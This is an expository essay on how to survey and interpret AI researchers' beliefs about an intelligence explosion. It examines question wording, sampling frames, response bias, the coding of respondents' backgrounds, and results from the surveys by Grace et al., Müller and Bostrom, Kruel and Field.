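*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025), reports the largest surveys to ask about an intelligence explosion. The surveys covered 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. Some of these researchers got one of three questions about an explosion, assigned at random.

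Two of the questions start from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as unaided machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The medians were the same in both years. The response counts come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| What respondents judged | Answers in 2023 | Median |
|---|---|---|
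| The argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years | 299 | About even chance (41–60%) |
| The chance that global technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold, after HLMI | 298 | 20% within 2 years, 80% within 30 |
| The chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions after HLMI | 282 | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |

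AI researchers can look sympathetic or sceptical depending on whether one quotes the 80% or the 10%. Grace and colleagues interpret the results to mean that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but gave it a substantial chance, which seems fair. Comparing surveys that use different questions can be misleading. If economists answered the third question for 2 years and engineers answered it for 30, their answers could differ by 50 percentage points even if the two groups agreed completely.

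The questions also cover different events. The argument in the first row combines a mild claim, that AI research would speed up progress, with a strong one, that it would do so more than tenfold in under five years. Respondents judged whether the whole argument was "broadly correct", so someone who accepted only the mild claim might reasonably say yes. The second question is about technology in general, so someone who expects the need for laboratories and factories to delay progress for years, even with brilliant AI, would give a low probability.

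In the third question, "vastly better" includes "vastly cheaper", so machines no more skilled than today's lawyers and engineers would qualify if they cost a thousandth as much. Hanson expects a decade-long transition to an economy dominated by AI, so he could give the 30-year version of the question a high probability without contradicting his arguments against foom.

HLMI is also a late starting point, since "every task" includes physical work. Suppose AI surpasses people at one job after another over forty years, with plumbing last. By then AI would be vastly better at most other jobs, and "vastly better at all professions" might be only a year away. Even someone who expects only gradual progress could therefore give a high probability to AI reaching that level within two years of HLMI. In the AI 2027 forecast, superintelligence covers only cognitive tasks, so it could arrive before HLMI.

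The time limits are also too coarse to distinguish a takeoff of three days from one of twenty months, or one of three years from one of twenty-nine. No question mentioned the number of projects. The answers are useful evidence about fast progress after human-level AI, but they do not show who believes in foom.

### Probabilities, cut-offs and other people's opinions

Probabilities give more information than yes-or-no answers, but analysts often convert them to yes or no afterwards. For the first question in 2023, AI Impacts reports that 9% of respondents thought the argument quite likely to be correct, 20% likely, 24% about an even chance, 24% unlikely and 23% quite unlikely. So 53% gave it at least an even chance, but only 29% called it likely or better. (A chart in the journal article mismatches the labels and percentage ranges, showing "quite likely" as 0–20%.) The corresponding figures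 in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) were 54% and 33%.

With 299 answers, the margin of error on the 53% is about six points either way, so the 2023 sample alone does not establish that most researchers give the argument even odds. The median only just falls in the "about even" band. A comparison of two professions' medians could therefore show one as undecided and the other as sceptical because a few people chose a neighbouring band.

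Survey writers also have to make sure that people give their own probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute's panel of AI experts did not do this for three scenarios of progress by 2030. Panellists instead predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for events. The average for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate, and expected 23% of colleagues to misjudge it as rapid, would also have answered 23%. The institute has since corrected its wording.

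### How much the wording can move an answer

Grace and colleagues tested how wording affects timelines. They asked half of the respondents for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. These are two ways of describing the same probability curve, yet the first group put a 50% chance 34 years away and the second group put it 17 years away.

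Another comparison produced an even larger difference. Some respondents forecast HLMI, which is about tasks, and others forecast the "full automation of labour", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2047 and of full automation at 2116, although the dates should be close together because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. The questions also differed in other ways. Only respondents who forecast HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who forecast full automation first considered four specific occupations and then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated.

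These effects are large compared with the differences researchers are looking for. Between 2022 and 2023, a year that included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Whether the question used fixed years or fixed probabilities changed the forecast by 17 years.

If every group gets the same mixture of wordings, most of the effect of wording cancels out, but small samples may not be evenly mixed. If 60% of the economists and 40% of the engineers in a survey got the fixed-years version, that alone could make the economists' average forecast about three years later. Comparing separate surveys is much riskier. Professions may also read the same words differently. "Occupation" may make an economist think of wages and hiring, and a programmer think of a list of tasks.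 Randomly assigning the wordings can't remove that difference.

These surveys asked the two takeoff questions, about what follows HLMI, only with fixed periods of 2 and 30 years. If asking about fixed periods leads to later estimates for takeoff, as it does for timelines, the answers make AI researchers look more sceptical than they are.

### Timelines and harm

The date by which someone expects human-level AI is a poor measure of their view on takeoff, as Tomasik's guess about Musk showed. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel forecasts both. He expects automated AI research to compress a great deal of progress into a single year, and he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Someone else could expect the same compression, but in 2060. Patel calls AI at this level superintelligence,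 but it is closer to what Grace and colleagues mean by HLMI, so a question about what happens after HLMI would not capture most of the acceleration he expects.

Even "HLMI" has more than one definition. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and the median forecast is 2030. The difference from 2047 could arise because this definition leaves out physical work or because the respondents chose to enter a forecasting exercise.

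Timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions, but people's answers to them may well be related. In Davidson's model, if human-level AI needs less computing power, it arrives sooner, and the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them is also likely to be smaller. Companies would also still be using only a small share of the world's chips for their largest training runs, so they could cross the gap quickly by using more. People in one profession might therefore expect a fast takeoff simply because they have short timelines. Researchers need both answers from each person to test this.

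Expected harm is a worse substitute. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that 68% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Neither view depends on how fast AI improves. The answers are also not very coherent. The median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI was 5%, but it was 10% when the question was about the same outcome caused by a failure to control AI, which is only one of the ways it could happen. AI Impacts thought the same result in 2022 might be noise, but it appeared again in 2023 with far more respondents.

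Support for regulation is an even less direct measure of belief in takeoff. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher who expects no takeoff could still favour this because of misinformation, which 86% of respondents in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

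### Questions for a better survey

A good starting point would be AI that can do every part of AI research as well as the best human researchers, and more cheaply. This is when the feedback loop closes, and it doesn't depend on robots learning plumbing. Respondents would give their own probabilities, with zero allowed, to these questions:

1. **Arrival.** How likely is such AI by 2030, 2040 and 2060? A random half of each profession would instead give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.
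2. **Duration.** Suppose it arrives. How likely is AI much better than the best human experts at every cognitive task within one month, one year, five years and thirty years?
3. **Pace.** How likely is it that some twelve-month period after its arrival will contain more than 3, 10 or 30 years' worth of AI progress at the average pace of 2020–2025?
4. **Smoothness.** How likely is it that AI was already doing most of the work in AI research a year before it could do all of it?
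5. **Competition.** Suppose the step to superhuman AI takes less than a year. How likely is it that every other project is then too far behind to catch up?
6. **Harm.** How likely is an extremely bad outcome if that step takes less than a year, and if it takes more than ten?

The fifth question is conditional because two separate estimates don't determine the chance that both events happen. If someone gives a 30% chance to a takeoff of under a year and, separately, a 30% chance to a single dominant project, the chance of both could be anything from 0 to 30%. If the same person gives a single project a 50% chance of dominating if such a takeoff happens, the chance of both is 30% × 50% = 15%. Researchers can compare this probability of foom across professions without first deciding who counts as a believer.

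## How to record background and choose whom to ask

Researchers have to decide who counts as an economist or an engineer, and some people, such as Robin Hanson, are hard to classify. His CV lists a first degree in physics, master's degrees in physics and philosophy of science, five years of machine-learning research at Lockheed, four years of Bayesian statistics at NASA, a doctorate from Caltech and, since 1999, a post in economics. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the interviewers call him simply an economist.

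### Six measures of background

The last column of the table shows how each measure would have classified Hanson in 2014, the year of Tomasik's graph.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Hanson in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree field | Early training | Everything learned since | Physics, philosophy of science or social science |
| Current occupation | Present colleagues and incentives | Earlier careers | Economist |
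| Employer type | Access to unreleased systems, financial interests | What the person does there | University |
| Years of practice | Length of experience | What the work was, and how long ago | Nine in AI, ending in 1993 |
| Daily work | Whether the person builds working systems | Little, but public records seldom describe it | Economic research and teaching, formerly AI research and programming |
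| Self-rated expertise | Knowledge that a job title does not reveal | Differences in modesty and in standards | Unknown |

A question about academic discipline can fail if its answer options omit a relevant field. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked the experts they polled in 2012 and 2013 for one "main home academic discipline". Of the 170 responses, 107 were computer science and 20 were philosophy. Economics was not on the list, so any economists had to choose "other", and their answers can't be separated out and compared with those of computer scientists.

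Researchers should record when respondents worked in a field as well as for how long, because fields change. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson recalls presenting a paper on probability at a leading AI conference in 1991, where a questioner wondered how it could be AI "since it uses math". Nine years in AI during that period taught different lessons from nine years of training neural networks since 2015. Dates also show whether someone's beliefs came before their training or job. Hanson published "Is a Singularity Just Around the Corner?" in June 1998, a year before he took up his economics post, though by then he had almost finished a doctorate in social science. Some people may choose a field because of what they already believe, and researchers cannot check this without dates.

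Daily work is the measure of background that best matches the claim about builders, though Tomasik used years in commercial software instead, mainly because years are more objective. A survey can include a direct question about daily work. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a study of opinions about machine consciousness, has separate questions for seniority, employer, areas of expertise and position. Respondents can tick more than one position from a list that includes research scientist, research engineer and manager, so someone who does two jobs can report both.

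Self-rated expertise is the least reliable of the six. Müller and Bostrom's respondents rated their expertise in technical AI work from 0 to 9, and the average was 6.26. A philosopher who has read a lot about neural networks and an engineer who has trained hundreds might both choose 7. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a more concrete test, asking how well people knew particular concepts. These included Markov random fields, from machine learning, and instrumental convergence, the idea from AI safety that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. People still grade themselves on this test, and anyone who worries about foom has a reason to learn the vocabulary of AI safety, so knowing it may be a result of the belief rather than part of the person's background.

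In his 2014 objection to Bostrom on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson draws on his years in AI, but he also argues, as an economist would, that a project which isolates itself to protect its discoveries gives up the revenue from selling them. No single label would explain this reasoning. Researchers could count him as an economist in their main analysis and as a former AI researcher in a second one, provided they fixed both rules before looking at the answers. The sample is too small if reclassifying one person changes the result.

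### Coding background without seeing the belief

Tomasik judged both the careers and the opinions on his graph. Discussing Musk on Reducing Suffering, he says that managing software projects should arguably count as experience, because managers also learn how complex software is and how long it takes. He cut Gates's 33 years at Microsoft to about 20, "arbitrarily" by his own account, because much of Gates's attention went to the business. Running a company differs from managing programmers, so the two decisions may be consistent. But the cut moved the one clear believer with a long career towards the inexperienced end of the graph, which fits Tomasik's hunch that believers have less experience. Readers can't tell whether knowing Gates's view affected the decision, and Tomasik may not know either.

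Small biases in classifying careers can create a link between background and belief where none exists. Suppose 100 believers and 100 sceptics each include 40 clear builders, 40 clear theorists and 20 people who could be either. If the person classifying them suspects that builders are sceptical, they might count 15 of the 20 ambiguous sceptics as builders, but only 5 of the 20 ambiguous believers, and count the rest as theorists. Believers would then make up 45% of the people classified as builders and 55% of those classified as theorists.

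Having different people code careers and opinions keeps one judgement from influencing the other. One person prepares a career history for each subject, leaving out the name and any opinions. Two coders classify each history separately, using written rules for questions such as whether management counts. Other people code the statements about takeoff without seeing the careers, and nobody combines the two files until all the coding is done. An ordinary CV would reveal too much, since Hanson's lists *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* among his publications. Coders would also recognise some famous people from their jobs alone, so the method works better for ordinary professionals than for well-known ones.

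Coders need practice applying the rules consistently. For the 30 interviews that accompany Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, four researchers each coded one transcript alone, compared their results and revised the scheme before dividing up the rest.

Survey respondents classify themselves, and the order of the questions can affect their answers. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to rate their own expertise after making the forecasts, so those who had just struggled with the forecasts may have rated their expertise lower. Asking about careers first might prompt economists to answer the way they think economists are expected to. Taking career facts from public records avoids both problems.

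### Who counts as an AI expert

Many studies report the views of "AI experts" as if they were one profession. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the experts whom policymakers consult as an overlapping set of computer scientists, technology leaders and think-tank researchers. Fisher and Severini divide the wider debate into "transformationalists", who expect human-level AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. In their view, the two sides disagree mainly about questions that technical knowledge cannot settle: whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether technological progress will keep accelerating. Fisher and Severini want philosophers of science and history, epistemologists and political theorists to count as experts too.

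This argument is more persuasive for forecasts of the next century of technology than for foom. Knowing how to train a neural network helps little in predicting long-run growth. But the speed of a software takeoff depends on factors such as how much research effort each improvement takes and whether experiments have to run at full scale. People inside AI companies can measure some of these factors, unlike a philosopher of history. A good study of belief in foom would include both kinds of people and keep them in separate groups.

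Fisher and Severini also list people from different professions on each side. The transformationalists include a computer scientist (Vinge), a philosopher (Bostrom) and a company head (Altman). The skeptics include the philosophers John Searle and Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Fisher and Severini chose these people to illustrate positions, so the lists don't show how common each view is in each field.

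Surveys define "expert" in very different ways. Pew Research Center counted people in the United States as "AI experts" if their work related to AI and they had presented or published at one of 21 conferences in 2023 or 2024. These ranged from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to the AI in Finance Summit New York, so a theorist and a bank manager could both qualify. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, covered 277 experts: 97 think-tank researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. A single figure for all 277 therefore gives think-tank researchers more weight than any other group.

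Summaries can also merge groups that a study kept apart. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes employees of AI companies from policy researchers who study AI, but Wladawsky-Berger's blog summary (2026) reports them together as 52 "AI industry and policy experts". Readers cannot use that combined figure to test whether company staff are unusually likely to expect rapid progress.

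A survey should also separate executives from their staff. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that the company's official prediction need not be the view of most of its employees. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the people building the technology as "more bullish" than others, and its most extreme examples are the dates given by Anthropic and OpenAI. Those dates are for timelines, and they come from company announcements rather than a sample of engineers.

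### Where to find respondents

A sampling frame is the list or group from which a study draws its respondents. Every common frame leaves out people whose views may differ from those of the people it includes.

| Sampling frame | Main strength | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Named public figures | Their careers and reasons are on record | Favours people who want to talk about the subject |
| Conference attendees | The organisers have a complete list | The theme attracts people with similar views |
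| Published authors | Anyone can apply the same rule and find the same names | Omits engineers who do not publish |
| Company staff | They see unreleased systems and how AI research is done | No public list, and some may not feel free to answer |
| Online communities | Members already know the terms and arguments | Members joined because the subject interested them |

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two linked 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek professional association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. They describe the 2011 participants as mostly non-technical and often critical of grand claims about AI. The 2012 participants were committed to pursuing general AI, and the vast majority did technical work. A study that took its theorists from the 2011 conference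 and its builders from the 2012 conferences would probably conclude that builders are more likely to believe in rapid self-improvement, the opposite of Tomasik's result. Müller and Bostrom call the 2012 group "theoretical" when they compare opinions about harm, although they say most of its members did technical work.

Earlier surveys had worse sampling frames. Open Philanthropy criticized most of them because their participants were not mainly AI scientists, were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or had not met any objective standard. One of its examples was "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". From 2012 to 2017, Hanson asked experts he met at conferences and talks how far their part of AI had come towards human ability in the past twenty years, and many said 5 to 10%. He asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that later successes could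 not redefine it, but his sample still depended on which events he attended.

Open Philanthropy thought that only the survey of the most-cited authors avoided all three faults. But these authors are older and more senior than the average academic, so if they doubt rapid self-improvement, the reason could be their age rather than their professional background.

A sampling frame can also be too narrow to represent a profession. Field's survey included very few safety researchers (the published percentages fit 8 people out of 86), and most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. A difference between them and the academics might only reflect how that fellowship selects applicants. Letting people volunteer does not solve the problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected ratings from 272 specialists over three rounds, acknowledges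 that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

### When a low response rate matters

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." If sceptics refuse to respond more often than believers, a survey will overestimate the share of believers. The odds of belief among respondents equal the true odds multiplied by b/s, where b and s are the response rates among believers and everyone else, respectively.

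Suppose 20% of a profession believes in rapid AI self-improvement. If only 10% of believers and 10% of the others reply, about 20% of respondents will still be believers, though the margin of error will be wider because there are fewer answers. If 90% of believers and 52.5% of the others reply, the overall response rate is much higher, at 60%, but 30% of respondents will be believers.

Comparing professions requires b/s to be the same in each. If believers are twice as likely as others to reply in both professions, the survey will overstate belief in both, but the odds ratio between them will be right.

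To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors, and pressed them by email to answer. Three did. The two highly cited authors expected human-level AI earlier than their group's median and the philosophy attendee expected it later, so there was no sign that non-respondents in general expected later dates. But three answers are very few, and Müller and Bostrom compared them only on timelines, so we don't know whether non-respondents differ on takeoff.

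Efforts to raise the response rate can change who replies. After few people responded at first, Pew Research Center rewrote its invitations to emphasize the topic more, and offered a $25 gift card to a random half of 400 people to see if it helped. The new wording may have attracted people with strong opinions about AI, and the gift card may have attracted people with weaker ones.

### Why visible writers can mislead

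The same arithmetic applies to people who write in public, who are the basis for most casual claims about who believes in foom. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 philosophers and 1,000 engineers, 20% of each profession believe in foom. Among the philosophers, 10% of believers and 2% of nonbelievers write about it publicly. Among the engineers, 1% do, whatever they believe.

| | Philosophers | Engineers |
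|---|---|---|
| Believers who write | 10% of 200 = 20 | 1% of 200 = 2 |
| Others who write | 2% of 800 = 16 | 1% of 800 = 8 |
| Believers among the writers | 20 of 36 = 56% | 2 of 10 = 20% |

A reader who knew only the writers would find belief almost three times as common among philosophers as among engineers, even though it is equally common in both professions. Philosophers would also make up 20 of the 22 visible believers, so foom would look like a philosopher's idea. If reporters often asked sceptical engineers for a rebuttal, and 3% of these engineers spoke up, only 2 of the 26 visible engineers, or 8%, would be believers.

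These rates are invented, but there is some reason to think believers write more. Fisher and Severini observe that the firmest academic skeptics are often unwilling to discuss human-level AI. MIRI suspected a similar bias in a database of AI predictions, because people who expected AI soon were more likely to make a prediction. Neither source compares philosophers with engineers, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

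Collecting more writers would not reduce the false difference. With ten times as many, the shares would still be 56% and 20%, and only the margins of error would narrow. A hundred philosophers picked at random from university staff lists, most of whom have never written about AI, would give a better estimate for the profession.

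## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers show

Since 2011 several people have questioned AI researchers directly rather than relying on the few who write in public. Most asked when human-level AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. Müller and Bostrom, who polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, also asked how soon superintelligence would follow, and they published each group's answers separately. Their poll is the best early test of whether researchers with different backgrounds disagree about takeoff, although the result depends heavily on how one labels the groups.

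### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. This is a lower bar than the "every task" in Grace and colleagues' surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of it, and within 30 years.

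| Group | Responses | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 10% | 60% | 2048 | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 15% | 90% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 5% | 55% | 2050 | 6% |
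| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 5% | 50% | 2050 | 8% |

None of these medians is close to a confident belief in foom. Even at the AGI conferences, the median respondent gave superintelligence only a 15% chance of arriving within two years, and most versions of a hard takeoff are faster than that.

The groups differed much more on the 30-year question. Individual answers to it had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across all respondents. If answers varied about as much inside each group, the average for a group of 26 to 43 people could easily be off by 10 to 14 points. Chance could therefore explain the differences among the philosophy conference, the Greek association and the most-cited authors, but it is unlikely to explain the 30 to 40 points that separate all three from the AGI conferences.

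Müller and Bostrom label the AGI researchers "theoretical" when discussing harm, although those researchers do mostly technical work. The next table therefore groups the takeoff answers under different labels. It averages the group medians, weighted by number of responses, which gives only a rough estimate of a combined group's views.

| Where the AGI conferences go | Within 2 years: theoretical | Within 2 years: technical | Within 30 years: theoretical | Within 30 years: technical |
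|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the theorists, as in the discussion of harm | 13% | 5% | 79% | 52% |
| With the technical groups, by daily work | 10% | 11% | 60% | 74% |
| Left out | 10% | 5% | 60% | 52% |

If the AGI researchers count as theorists, theorists are more inclined than technical researchers to expect superintelligence to follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which fits Tomasik's hunch. If they count as technical researchers, the technical group is more inclined to expect it within 30 years of HLMI, and the two groups are equally inclined to expect it within two years. If they are left out, theorists are slightly more inclined to expect it, but the difference could be due to chance.

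This conclusion depends on 72 people who were set apart by a commitment to pursuing general AI directly, which neither label describes. Müller and Bostrom call this the position of a small minority. The group also had unusual ideas about how to build general AI. Asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 46% chose whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software, compared with none of the most-cited authors. The gap probably reflects who attended more than what technical work had taught them, since people who thought general AI was a distant prospect had little reason to spend a week in Oxford discussing how to build it.

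Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, but most of the Greek researchers and highly cited authors had probably never heard of either man. Müller and Bostrom think this explains some of the difference in response rates. They counted anyone who belonged to two groups in both, so the groups overlap slightly.

In 2012 and 2013, just under 40% of respondents picked artificial neural networks as an approach that might contribute most to HLMI, fewer than picked cognitive science. Today's leading AI systems are all neural networks, and someone's view of how fast such systems could improve might differ a lot from their view of an unknown future design.

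### Kruel's interviews

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong contributor, asked a question much closer to foom. He asked how likely an AI with roughly professional human-level ability in science, mathematics, engineering and programming would be to modify itself until it was vastly superhuman "within a matter of hours/days/< 5 years". In earlier versions, he asked about "human level" AI instead, and some people received both. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces his questions and dates the interviews to 2011–2013.

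The answers below come from seven people who do different kinds of work. Seven is too few to compare rates across professions, but enough to show that job title is a poor predictor of a person's answer.

| Person | Work at the time | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pei Wang | Building general-purpose AI systems | Not convinced that it is possible at all |
| Paul Cohen | Professor, modelling child development with robots and software agents | Quite sure that an AI able to read and understand would far outdo people within days, weeks or months |
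| Michael Littman | Professor, developing learning algorithms and sometimes demonstrating them on robots | Essentially zero within days, 1% within five years |
| William Uther | AI researcher | Unlikely on any of the timescales |
| J. Storrs Hall | Independent scientist and author | Out of reach in 1970, probably trivial by 2050 |
| Abram Demski | Doctoral student interested in logic and probability | Near zero without more computing power; with it, 1% within hours, 5% within days, 90% within five years |
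| Shane Legg | Theorist of superintelligent machines, and co-founder of the AI company DeepMind | Could be very fast, could be impossible |

Littman thought intelligence depended on "experimenting with the world and seeing what works", so a machine could not speed it up by looking inward. Working with robots might teach that view. But Cohen, who also worked with robots, expected an extremely fast takeoff, even though he thought human-level reasoning was "still well beyond our grasp". He thought reaching that level was the difficult part.

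Uther's objection came from thinking about organisations. He asked why, if a laboratory with fifty researchers is smarter than one person, laboratories had not already designed better laboratories until they far outpaced the rest of the world. He added that he had had an internet connection for years and was not superhuman yet. Neither point requires programming experience, and Hanson could have made both as an economist.

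Demski's answer depends almost entirely on hardware. He thought a system confined to its original computers might become superhuman within five years, but not massively so. He gave a system that copied itself or found more processing power a 90% chance of becoming massively superhuman. Littman and Demski may therefore have been answering different questions when they gave 1% and 90%. A survey that doesn't mention hardware would leave respondents to make their own assumptions about it.

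Hall's answer depends on when the takeoff happens. In 1970 the world's computers might just have been able to run one human-equivalent program, and improving itself to a superhuman level would have been far too much work for that program. By 2050 computing would be cheap and the algorithms freely available. Tomasik's graph places Hall on the soft-takeoff side, which fits Hall's remark to Kruel that experiments and data hold science back more than a lack of intelligence does. But Hall plainly thought that a late enough takeoff could be easy.

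Legg is hard to place by occupation because he was a theorist, a company researcher and arguably a builder. Kruel introduced him as a researcher on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, and according to TIME he had been chief scientist of DeepMind since its founding. He expected the people who understood the first human-level system to scale it up beyond human ability, after which the machine would probably improve itself. He didn't claim to know how fast that would be.

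AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees. Of the 27 who gave usably detailed timeline forecasts, it classes 10 as AGI researchers, 13 as other AI researchers, one as a futurist and three as none of these. It does not tally the takeoff answers by group. In many of those answers, the interviewee set conditions or rejected the premise, so converting them to probabilities would take much guesswork. The way interviewees were chosen would also make a tally less reliable. For example, Kruel interviewed Demski because a LessWrong contributor was worried about Demski's work on self-improving AI. Kruel also told the experts he emailed that he was writing for LessWrong, and any who looked it up would have found Yudkowsky's forum.

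### Employer, seniority and region in the largest survey

Grace and colleagues had a much better sampling frame for their 2023 survey. They emailed all 18,459 people they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 15% replied. They described the subject vaguely in the invitation and paid respondents $50, which should have brought in people with no particular interest in the future of AI. Only 7.6% of those asked had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) might arrive.

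Whether researchers worked in industry or academia made very little difference to their answers. The median researcher in each group gave a 5% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. Industry researchers were only slightly more hopeful about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Their median probability of an extremely good outcome was 12.75%, compared with 10% in academia.

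Seniority had no consistent effect either. Researchers who had spent longer in their field were a little less worried. Among those with at least five years, 54% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 51% of those with at least ten years and 48% of those with at least twenty. Tomasik might have expected that direction. But among respondents with over a thousand citations, another measure of seniority, 59% gave that answer, about the same as the 58% for all respondents. Neither time in the field nor citations had a significant effect on when people expected HLMI, although each comparison divided only about two hundred people into four groups.

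The region where respondents earned their first degree mattered more. Those who studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier and gave a higher median chance of extinction, 10% compared with 5% for those who studied in Europe and North America.

These comparisons are all about timelines or harm. Grace and colleagues also asked about an intelligence explosion, but their appendix on demographic differences doesn't break those answers down by employer, seniority or region. Only about 300 people answered each explosion question, so a breakdown could easily miss a moderate difference. If a quarter of the 300 worked in industry, the share who gave the argument for an explosion at least an even chance would have to differ between industry and academia by about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant.

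"Industry" also covers much more than the frontier AI companies. It would include both an engineer who works on product recommendations at a shopping website and a scientist who trains the world's most capable model. If belief in rapid takeoff is concentrated in a handful of firms, averaging their researchers' answers with those from every other company that publishes AI research would hide most of that concentration.

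The survey also doesn't show clearly whether researchers' views depend on how much they have thought about the subject, because two tables in its appendix seem to conflict. In one, 71% of the researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In the other, the median estimate among those who had thought more is 5%, so at least half of them gave 5% or less. The tables can't both be right unless they define the group differently.

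Grace and colleagues also compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that people in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents. The overall figures therefore give academics more weight than their numbers in the field justify. This does not necessarily bias a comparison between industry and academia, because the industry researchers who replied may resemble those who didn't.

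### Company researchers and academics in 2025

Field and colleagues compared the views of researchers at frontier AI companies and universities. In August and September 2025 they interviewed seven research scientists at frontier companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, three people elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and what to do about it.

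Researchers disagreed most clearly about whether AI would come to automate AI research. Most of the company researchers thought steady improvement of existing methods offered a fairly clear path to that point. Academics were more divided, and several thought that overcoming major obstacles would require new ideas. People who had left frontier companies held mixed views, while those in other industry jobs and at nonprofits mostly saw major obstacles. Field and colleagues also report that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth.

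This difference is only a tendency, and there are clear exceptions on both sides. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. One company scientist rejected the idea that self-improvement would suddenly start working and expected something "much more gradual". A PhD student doubited that current models could produce ideas that change a whole field, but expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two. It isn't obvious whether that student saw a clear path or a major obstacle.

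Doubts about explosive growth were common outside universities. Interviewees raised technical reasons for doubt in 16 of the 25 interviews. Only nine interviewees were academics, so at least seven of those 16 worked elsewhere. Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least 11 of them also raised technical doubts. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement.

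The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. If six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path, the gap would have been 41 percentage points, but Fisher's exact test would have given p = 0.15, the same as for Tomasik's graph. Like the people on the graph, the participants were not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. They deliberately looked for people who disagreed with one another. That is a sensible way to collect arguments, but it makes the share holding each view hard to interpret, especially if company researchers and academics came mainly through different routes.

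The classification of the answers is a further weakness. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read the transcripts one at a time and sorted the participants' positions into categories. The published example prompt, for a question about whether companies would release their models, includes the participant's type of organisation. If the other prompts did the same, the coding was not blind to background. An ambiguous remark could then count as scepticism when it came from an academic and as ordinary caution when it came from a company scientist. Repeating the classification without the employer in the prompt would be an easy way to check for this bias.

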